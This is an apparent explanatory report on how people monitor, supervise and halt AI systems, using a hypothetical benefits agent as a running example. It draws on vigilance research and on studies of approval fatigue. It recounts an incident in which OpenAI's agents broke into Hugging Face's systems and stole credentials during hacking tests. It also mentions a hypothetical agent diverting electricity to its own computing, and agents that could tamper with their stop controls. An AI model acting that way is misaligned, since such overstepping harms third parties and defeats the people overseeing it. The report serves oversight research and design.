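The test signalled a change for four types of finding, but it is unclear whether any of these signals reflected a real fault. Luis and colleagues ran many tests without correcting for their number, so some signals may have been due to chance. They had no independent diagnoses to show whether the AI had become less accurate, and the study did not include a known fault for the monitoring to detect. The study therefore shows that hospitals can run this kind of monitoring, but not how reliably it detects a dangerous change.

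A similar adjustment would help the benefits office avoid false alarms on days when many weak claims arrive. But adjusting for the wrong thing can hide a fault. If the model included each claimant's recorded income, it would predict refusals for people whose yearly pay looked like monthly pay, and their wrong refusals would hardly affect the score.

Luis and colleagues could report these results for only one of the two trusts. The platform kept its raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the second trust's data after that. A slow change could easily go unnoticed for more than 30 days, so the same policy in the benefits office might delete the evidence before anyone looked for it.

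Automation can also remove a source of evidence. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that hospitals normally check for discrepancies between reports, but can no longer do so once radiologists stop reading the X-rays that AI reports as normal. It suggests that radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays. Reports of harm are too rare to replace such checks. The benefits office has the same problem with the 8,000 claims that no caseworker sees.

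How often medical AI gets worse over time is uncertain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found some deterioration in 91 per cent of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, but cautions that this figure is not the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate. It also recommends that hospitals set separate warning and stop thresholds in advance.

Regulators have not yet settled on thresholds or methods. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sought advice on both in a *Request For Public Comment*, including how companies and hospitals define a decline in performance and what prompts them to investigate. The document states that it is not guidance. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops had similar questions, including how to tell when a model is out of date.

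### Eleven days to identify an intruder

One organisation can detect a problem while the organisation that caused it remains unaware, as happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

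Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used AI to sort through security signals and that a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. The company then closed the weaknesses, removed the intruder and replaced the stolen credentials. Tom's Hardware reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection around Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that some of the delay came after the software had picked up the signal.

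When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what followed. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual account activity, but staff did not yet connect this with Hugging Face. Shortly after investigating the alert, OpenAI stopped the evaluations that were running. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that an intruder had stolen those credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

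Identifying the source therefore took 11 days from the start of the attack and a week from its end. Hugging Face had protected itself without knowing the source, but only OpenAI could stop the evaluations behind the attack. OpenAI stopped them only after its own security tool raised an alert on 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

The two companies each had part of the evidence, and the evidence could easily be split the same way with the benefits agent. The tax authority would know that it had started reporting yearly pay, but not that the change affected housing claims. The office would see more refusals without knowing why. A notice from the tax authority before it changed its records might prevent more harm than a better statistical test.

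### Changes that nobody thought to measure

People tend to measure what is easy to measure. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops called this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching only where there is light. The benefits office can easily count refusals, but has more trouble counting people who abandon their claims because a new version of the agent asks confusing questions. Even a perfect audit of the 8,000 daily decisions would miss these people, because their claims never reach a decision. To find them, the office would have to count unfinished forms or speak to people who had given up.

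Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. After a model update, the agent might refuse 80 more eligible households a day and grant support to 80 more ineligible ones. The number of refusals would stay the same, but the error rate would rise from 2 to 4 per cent. An audit of 100 decisions a day would need about four days to detect the increase.

One partial remedy is to flag anything unfamiliar, whatever its cause. Cook and colleagues' software raises an alert when the data include a new scanner model or a value outside the previous range. A similar check in the benefits office would flag a monthly income of €24,000 even if nobody had considered that the figure might be yearly pay. But it would miss the same error for a part-time worker who earns €4,800 a year, because that figure is a believable monthly income.

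The office can still decide how much undetected harm it will accept. If it wants to detect a rise in errors from 2 to 3 per cent before the agent makes 300 extra errors, it needs about 375 audits a day. If it cannot afford that many, it could raise the alarm on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms. Either choice is easier to defend than setting the number of audits by the budget alone.

Even frequent audits don't help if a single action does all the damage. If an agent deletes every claimant's record or sends their bank details to the wrong address, there is no time for a pattern to emerge. Partnership on AI recommends layers of checks before, during and across an agent's steps, because no single check catches every failure. Checking agents while they work is still an open research problem. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio,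 Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list real-time monitoring of agents and the ability to intervene while they run among the most urgent priorities.

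## Can a person notice the change and act in time?

An overseer can usually act in time if a clear alarm leaves minutes or hours to respond. People do much worse when they have to watch a reliable system for long periods and notice a fault that looks like normal work, as supervisors of AI agents often do.

### Sensitivity and threshold

An overseer has to tell faulty behaviour from normal behaviour on uncertain evidence. Signal detection theory describes tasks like this. It separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell the two kinds of behaviour apart, from the threshold, which is how much evidence they require before they act. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness.

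Take a caseworker who reviews the benefits agent's refusals. Let *H* be the share of wrong refusals that the caseworker flags, and *F* their false alarm rate. Their sensitivity, *d′*, is:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a share into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations. A caseworker who flags 84 per cent of the wrong refusals and 16 per cent of the correct ones has a sensitivity, *d′*, of 1 − (−1) = 2. If they become more suspicious, both percentages rise but *d′* stays the same, and they need better information or more skill to raise it.

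The best threshold depends on how rare faults are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formula:

*β* = [P(normal) ÷ P(fault)] × [(*V*₁ + *C*₁) ÷ (*V*₂ + *C*₂)]

*V*₁ is the value of leaving a correct decision alone and *C*₁ the cost of a false alarm. *V*₂ is the value of catching a fault and *C*₂ the cost of missing one. The result, *β*, is how many times more likely the evidence must be under a fault than under normal behaviour before it makes sense to act. These are the results for a caseworker who always uses the best threshold:

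| Situation | Sensitivity | *β* | Faults caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of decisions are wrong, and both mistakes matter equally | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 is wrong, and both mistakes matter equally | 2 | 999 | Under 1% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 is wrong, and a miss matters 100 times as much | 2 | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| The same, with better information | 3 | 10 | 77% | 1.2% |

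So a caseworker can miss more than half of the serious errors without being lazy or careless. When errors are rare, most suspicious cases turn out to be fine, and it is sensible to let many of them go. Better information helps more than telling staff to be vigilant, because it lets staff catch more errors with fewer false alarms.

The formula's result also depends on whose losses it includes. Claimants suffer most of the harm from a missed fault, while the overseer may get the blame for a needless pause and the backlog it creates. An overseer who weighs only their own risks will wait for too much evidence. The office can correct this by promising not to punish an unnecessary pause if the overseer had a reason for it.

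### Rare faults and frequent false alarms

Experiments confirm that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for a target that appeared in either 50 per cent or 1 per cent of trials. They missed 7 per cent of the frequent targets and 30 per cent of the rare ones, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

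Part of the explanation is a higher threshold for reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people make fewer false alarms and fewer correct detections. But they also decide sooner that nothing is there, and look at fewer of the objects in each image. A caseworker who has seen hundreds of correct refusals may therefore stop reading the pay record, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

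False alarms discourage people from responding at all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a task and interrupted them with alarms that were genuine 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Most students responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were genuine. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) similarly found that doctors and nurses in primary care were about 30 per cent less likely to accept a computer's reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. In the benefits office, where perhaps one alert in 23 would be real, staff could easily learn to dismiss them all.

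### What an overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as signal detection. In their account, overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to intervene. They list three conditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention. The clerk with the stop button, who watched 8,000 decisions a day go past, had trouble with all five:

| Condition | What it requires | The clerk's problem |
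|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The relevant cues reach the overseer in time | The daily totals go to a manager |
| Information detection | The overseer can pick out those cues | The 400 extra refusals are scattered through a long list |
| Information interpretation | The overseer understands what the cues mean | "Income above the limit" is also the usual reason for a correct refusal |
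| Oversight capability | The overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act | The clerk may press the button but fears causing a backlog |
| Intervention feasibility | A suitable action is available at a tolerable cost | The only option is to stop every claim |

The monitoring conditions mostly determine sensitivity. Willingness to act and the drawbacks of acting affect the threshold, so training the clerk to read pay records would do little good if the clerk still expected a reprimand for pausing the agent.

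Adding a second overseer can create a risk that each will leave the responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

During the Second World War, Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Norman Mackworth (1948) had people spend two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. They missed about 16 per cent of these double jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 per cent in each later half-hour.

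The double jump was easy to see but lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image, by contrast, stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A benefits overseer has both kinds of task, such as watching a list of decisions that scrolls away and reading a chart of daily refusals that can still be checked later.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) added the problem of operators' skill. It is an argument about process plants and aircraft, not an experiment. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. Those people get little practice, and the situations in which they must take over are likely to be unusual and difficult. Ironically, the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their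 operators gain the least experience from daily work.

Bainbridge also observed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. An agent that guessed the missing figures when a data feed broke would similarly hide the problem, and the office might notice only when the guesses became absurd.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of experiments on what happens when people trust automated systems too much. It defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less well than one should, and so detecting its failures late or never. In one study it discusses, participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the engine gauges. Participants whose software's reliability stayed constant became much worse at noticing its failures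 than those whose software's reliability varied. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, both groups did well.

This suggests that complacency depends largely on where people direct their attention when they have too much to do. An overseer who also answers the telephone and writes reports will tend to neglect whatever seems to be working. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

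### Seconds to take over a car

Drivers of automated cars need time to take control even after an alarm sounds. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at something else, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

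These averages describe only the first response. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) told 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency, and the drivers took 2 to 26 seconds to do so. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A driver given three seconds' warning may therefore have the wheel before they understand the traffic again.

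In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that the automated system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement each time the classification changed. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to keep the car from braking for false alarms, so the warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

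The operator was watching a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to address their complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Its managers rarely reviewed the video it had of operators at work.

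The crash illustrates the trade-off in the threshold formula. Uber's engineers made the system less likely to brake unnecessarily and relied on a person to intervene when it failed to brake for a real hazard. But the car usually drove itself without trouble, so the person had to keep watching for a rare event, which Mackworth's observers found hard.

A person overseeing a benefits agent has far more time to act than a driver. If the agent starts misreading pay records in the morning, pausing it at noon still protects everyone who applies that afternoon. For this kind of fault, noticing the change matters more than reacting quickly. Overseeing an agent that can delete records is more like driving, since the agent might finish before a person has read the warning.

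### How people supervise coding agents

Most evidence on how people supervise AI agents comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median was 45 seconds.

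Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. It argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that lawmakers should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene.

The figures are consistent with this interpretation, but they don't show that people interrupt at the right moments. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone. Many of these interruptions were ordinary steering, and the study does not report how many dangerous actions users failed to interrupt.

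The experienced users were also unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. They may have taken on harder tasks, which need more correction. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that software is easier to supervise than most work because people can test it before releasing it. People may also intervene less as an agent improves. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

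### Approval fatigue

Requiring a person to approve every action also has a poor record. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of the tool's permission requests, although they reject 39 per cent of its plans. Most of the requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how people respond to a harmful request, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

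Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected the command. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which fits approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after too many of them. But fatigue can't explain why roughly five in six testers approved the command even early on. They were working in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than usual. The company also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make automatic checking the default.

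People do better when they expect trouble. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players decided which commands to allow and missed about a third of the threats over some 40,000 plays. This evidence from a developer's blog is informal, but it fits the research on rare targets because players of such a game have good reason to look for threats.

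Requests can also be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader could have no basis for a decision.

Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. This weakens the more optimistic reading of Anthropic's figures, in which experienced users use automatic approval more often because they have learned when the agent is reliable.

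### Confident people who miss the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how people supervise an AI agent when nothing signals a problem. They asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks each with an agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed a visible check in another third, and in the rest passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements (a silent defect). The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

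The overseers found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the supervision is working.

Skill in the underlying task helped. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. For the benefits office, this suggests choosing an overseer who knows housing law over one who mainly knows the software.

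A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The size of the drop is very uncertain because the counts are small, few people took part, and the tasks differed in difficulty.

Supervision can help even if it is imperfect. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate websites containing manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes for extra purchases. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these tricks when they supervised an agent. But they focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed an action because the screen had already changed.

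### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of AI agents erodes the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision needs. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, and developers train the next model on those approvals, the model may learn to produce work that is easy to approve and hard to question.

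Their position paper draws on other people's research. There is solid evidence that attention declines during a long session, including the results from Mackworth's clock and the 1,053 testers. There is less evidence for a lasting loss of skill, but it is worrying. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 per cent of patients before it was introduced and in 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed.

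The feedback loop is the least certain part of the argument, since Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and do not measure it. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act and may already be several steps ahead. The distinction is reasonable, but Anthropic's experienced users do seem to have adapted their behaviour in some way, and nobody has measured whether they adapted well.

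### Which remedies have been shown to work

The most popular proposal is to reduce the number of alerts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats attention as a limited resource. A reviewer can read each of five well-chosen requests, but after three hundred routine ones is likely to approve a dangerous request by reflex.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives this idea only partial support. In its experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve or reject every action. For another, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

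| Group | Average requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Saw only what the model referred | 10 | 53.9% |
| Set standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Cutting the number of requests almost in half did not make people more careful with the rest. Standing rules did not reliably save time once the time spent choosing them is counted. They did worst because people chose "ask" for 81 per cent of them and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. All three groups felt about equally in control. However, the whole session averaged only about 11 minutes, including the questionnaires, so fatigue had little time to develop, and a longer trial might favour fewer requests.

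Improving the design of approval requests might help more than reducing their number. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes that agents show which files an action will touch and what it will change, but offers this as a hypothesis for later studies to test.

Another common suggestion is to plant test cases, such as deliberately wrong refusals, during normal work. They are a useful measure of supervision because they can show that it has stopped working before a real fault exposes the problem. Mitchell and colleagues would use a missed test case to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. The test should also include correct decisions that look odd, since an overseer who flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

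Planted cases have a mixed record of improving detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Making people work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly both failed. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Motivation and false feedback have reduced the tendency to miss rare targets in experiments, but an office that gave its overseers false feedback would be deceiving its own staff.

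Rotating observers has better support when the task is simple watching. When Mackworth let observers alternate half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline as it did in a continuous two-hour session. It is less clear how well this carries over to judging an agent's work, where a new overseer first has to find out what happened during the previous shift.

Bainbridge's argument implies that overseers should regularly practise working without the system, and the colonoscopy results make this more plausible. The benefits office could have each overseer decide a batch of claims by hand every week. The evidence that unused skills fade is much better than the evidence on how much practice would preserve them, so the office would have to choose the amount by judgement and test its staff from time to time.

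The effect of giving people more time is harder to assess. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, but part of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect. Time seems to help most when people have to use it for thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people, some of whom had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. They relied on wrong advice less than people who were simply shown an explanation. People gave their lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an office that chose software by staff satisfaction might well reject those designs.

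The benefits office could also give the overseer more time by holding each day's refusal letters until the next morning, so that the overseer can check the total before the letters go out. If refusals had jumped from 1,600 to 2,000, the overseer could stop the whole batch before any household received a wrong decision. Everyone whose refusal was correct would wait a day longer for their letter.

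## Does an interrupted system come to a safe halt?

Whether a halt is safe depends on what the system was doing when it stopped. An overseer who holds a benefits agent's refusal letters overnight can stop them without harm, because they haven't been sent. At noon on a working day, the agent has payments in the queue, letters in the post and claims half decided, so stopping it abruptly could hurt more households than the fault that prompted the halt.

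Machine builders have worked on this problem for decades. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes the power at once.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Removing the power isn't always the safest choice. A saw with an electric brake may stop sooner if the power stays on long enough to brake it, and a robot arm may need power to keep hold of a heavy part. But a machine that still has power can start moving again, so the standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

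### Why a chemical plant shuts down in sequence

A running chemical plant contains heat, pressure and reacting material. Perez explains that an abrupt halt can cause the accident it was meant to prevent, such as a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. For example, if operators switch off the cooling pumps while a reaction is still producing heat, the temperature keeps rising. They therefore have to shut the plant down in a set order.

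Engineers work out this order in advance and build several layers of protection around it. An operator can respond to an alarm. If that fails and a measurement crosses a threshold, sensors and valves automatically bring the plant to a defined safe state. In a common design, these shutdown valves also move to their safe positions if they lose power or the control signal. Relief valves and physical containment back up the automatic shutdown.

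An agent could similarly stop by default if its permission to act expired every few minutes unless the office renewed it. But the office would first have to decide which state is safe. Closing a fuel valve usually is, but shutting down a payment system can leave people without money for rent.

Software controls the automatic shutdown in many plants, and that software can also be attacked. In 2017, investigators found malware in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, but only because the malware had accidentally shut the plant down. The software that stops an AI agent also needs protection, both from outsiders and from the agent.

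### Six places to halt an agent

An AI agent is more spread out than a chemical plant. Its model produces instructions, and a separate program carries them out using tools and accounts. The model and the program often run on different companies' servers. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt such a system:

| Place | What a halt there stops | What can continue | Who usually controls it |
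|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | New instructions | Instructions the model has already issued | The model's provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent's use of a particular tool | The program may retry or use another tool | The deployer |
| The server that runs the program | The program | Another copy, if someone starts it elsewhere | The deployer or a cloud company |
| The servers that run the model | The model's replies to requests | The program and the tool calls it has already made | The model's provider |
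| The processors | Computing on that hardware | Effects on other systems | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The electricity supply | All the equipment on that supply | Effects on other systems | The power company or data centre |

The list is incomplete. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 revealed a seventh place, the channel the agents used to exchange messages. The order in the table is also not a shutdown sequence, since cutting the electricity first could destroy the logs that staff need to find out what happened.

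None of these halts undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. A letter it sent stays in the post, and the bank still holds a payment instruction it accepted a minute earlier. In one scenario Perez imagines, an agent diverts electricity from desalination plants to its own computing. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to return to full capacity while people go without drinking water.

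The separation between model and program makes an agent easier to stop. The model only produces text, such as "pay this household €600". The program has to send that instruction to the payment system, and it needs an account there to do so. Closing the account blocks new payments whatever the model produces.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches* that a halt can be narrow or broad at each level. An engineer can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and block one network address or many. A broader halt does more damage to people uninvolved in the incident, but it may be necessary if nobody knows where an agent is running. They recommend finding the least disruptive measure that would work and deciding how to check that it has worked.

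In the benefits office, staff should make that check at the receiving end, because the agent's control panel might show "paused" while another program is still working through letters the agent handed over. The post room and the bank can confirm that nothing new is arriving.

### Pausing, revoking access and undoing

A pause is usually the mildest form of interruption. The agent takes on no new work but keeps its memory and its place in each task. The office can let the agent finish its current step, much like a category 1 stop, or freeze it immediately. Freezing is better if the next step might do harm, but it leaves more work unfinished.

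Operators can cut off an agent's access to other systems by revoking its credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to connect to them. This works even if the agent doesn't respond to a pause command, because the other systems refuse its requests. Revocation can take effect late, since some systems check a key only at login and leave an open session running until it expires. It also doesn't cancel requests that the other systems have already accepted.

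A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state after a completed step. It lets the agent resume without repeating everything, but it also preserves mistakes. If the agent misread a yearly salary as monthly income before saving the checkpoint, resuming from it would lead to the same wrong refusal.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the software or data. It works well for the agent's instructions and less well for a shared database. If staff restored the office's records to their 8 a.m. state, they would erase the agent's errors along with every correction caseworkers had made since.

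Nobody can roll back a letter or a payment that has left the office. Staff can only take a compensating action, which offsets the original as far as possible, such as sending a correction letter or requesting repayment. Designers can pair each step with a compensating action in advance, so that staff can work backwards through an unfinished task. Google Cloud has suggested grouping an agent's actions into bundles that can be reversed as a unit. The bundles help only where every action in them has a reverse. For example, a family that gave up a flat after a wrong refusal may not get it back.

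### Halting the benefits agent at noon

Suppose the agent starts work at eight and begins to misread the pay records that morning. By noon it has decided 4,000 claims, half its daily total. It has granted 3,000 and refused 1,000, and about 200 of the refusals are wrong. Payments go out at six in the evening. The overseer now presses pause, with the day's work in this (invented) condition:

| State of the claim | Claims | What to do |
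|---|---|---|
| Not yet opened | Several hundred | Keep them in the queue and give urgent ones to caseworkers |
| Half decided | 20 | Discard the agent's work and start again from the form |
| Granted, with payment queued | 2,985 | Check a sample, then let the payments go |
| Granted, with a letter sent but no payment queued | 15 | Confirm that no payment exists, then schedule one by hand |
| Refused, with the letter not yet sent | 300 | Hold the letters and check the decisions |
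| Refused, with the letter sent | 700 | Check the decisions and correct the wrong ones |

The payment queue shows why the type of halt matters. If technical staff cut off the payment system to contain a fault that had wrongly refused 200 households, another 2,985 would miss a payment. Those payments are probably correct, because the fault makes incomes look too high and so should cause wrong refusals but not wrong grants. If the agent had instead been sending money to the wrong accounts, the payment system would be the first thing to cut off.

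At noon the overseer may not know which kind of fault it is, but staff have six hours to find out before the payments go out. They can leave the queue untouched, check 100 grants in five hours at three minutes each, and cancel the payments if they find something wrong. An office that paid each claim instantly could not do this. A delay before an irreversible step lets staff halt it safely, as the overnight delay does for letters.

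Holding the 300 unsent letters would spare about 60 households a wrong refusal. The office has already sent wrong refusals to about 140 others. Rechecking all 1,000 refusals would take 50 hours, so finishing that afternoon would take ten people working five hours each. They could start with refusals where the recorded income is implausibly high.

The 15 claims with a letter but no queued payment are easy to overlook because the agent's records may show them as finished. Each of those households has a letter promising money. Staff can find these claims by comparing the list of letters with the list of payments.

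Restarting creates the opposite risk. If the agent sent a payment instruction just before the pause but did not record it, it could send the instruction again when it resumes. Payment systems can prevent this if every instruction has a unique reference number and the system rejects repeats. Without such numbers, someone has to compare the agent's records with the bank's before the agent restarts.

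The pause also creates a backlog. If it lasts until the next morning, 4,000 claims will be waiting, and 8,000 more will arrive that day. The agent might clear them in hours, but any fault that survived the repair would then affect people faster than before. It would be safer to restart with a few hundred claims, audit them, and then increase the pace.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The losses of the American trading firm Knight Capital show what can happen when nobody has rehearsed stopping a system. On 1 August 2012, the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes through its automated trading system, which was ordinary software, not AI.

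Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market. The eighth still contained an old function that the firm had stopped using years before. The new system reused a setting that had once switched this function on, so when the market opened, the eighth server began to send orders and kept sending them after they had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades.

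According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, Knight had no procedures to guide its staff through such an incident. The staff searched for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

The people responding rolled back a running system before they knew what was wrong. The mistake is understandable, because removing the latest change is normally a sensible way to repair software. Stopping all orders first would have interrupted legitimate business, but doing so after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million, assuming an even rate of loss.

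Even then, Knight would not have been in a safe state. When the trading ended, the firm held unintended stock positions worth billions of dollars. Their value could change at any moment, and the firm still had to find someone to take them.

The benefits office can rehearse a halt much more easily than a stock trader can. It could pause the agent on a quiet morning, time how long letters and payments keep going out, and see whether staff can account for every open claim, none of which it would learn from checking only that the button turns the screen red.

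### The interruptibility principle and who does what

In May 2026, researchers, companies and public bodies met in Singapore to discuss AI safety, and the resulting guidance includes ten principles for managing agents. One of them, interruptibility, covers more than a stop button. It means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

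The guidance divides the work as follows:

| Who | Duty | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | Build controls that operate outside the agent's own reasoning, with steps between a slowdown and a full shutdown | The provider supplies a pause that works whatever the model produces |
| The deployer | Decide when to intervene, in proportion to the severity of the problem | The office sets the rise in refusals that leads to a pause |
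| Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs | Reverse the agent's effects on that environment when necessary, as well as halting it | The office, its cloud company or both restore altered records |

The intermediate steps are useful because an overseer who can only shut everything down will hesitate. A framework from IBM has a similar ladder that starts with limiting how often an agent may use its tools, moves on to isolating sensitive resources, and ends with a permanent shutdown. At 11 o'clock, with refusals high but still unexplained, the benefits overseer could slow the agent to a tenth of its speed. That would reduce the number of wrong refusals while staff investigated the cause.

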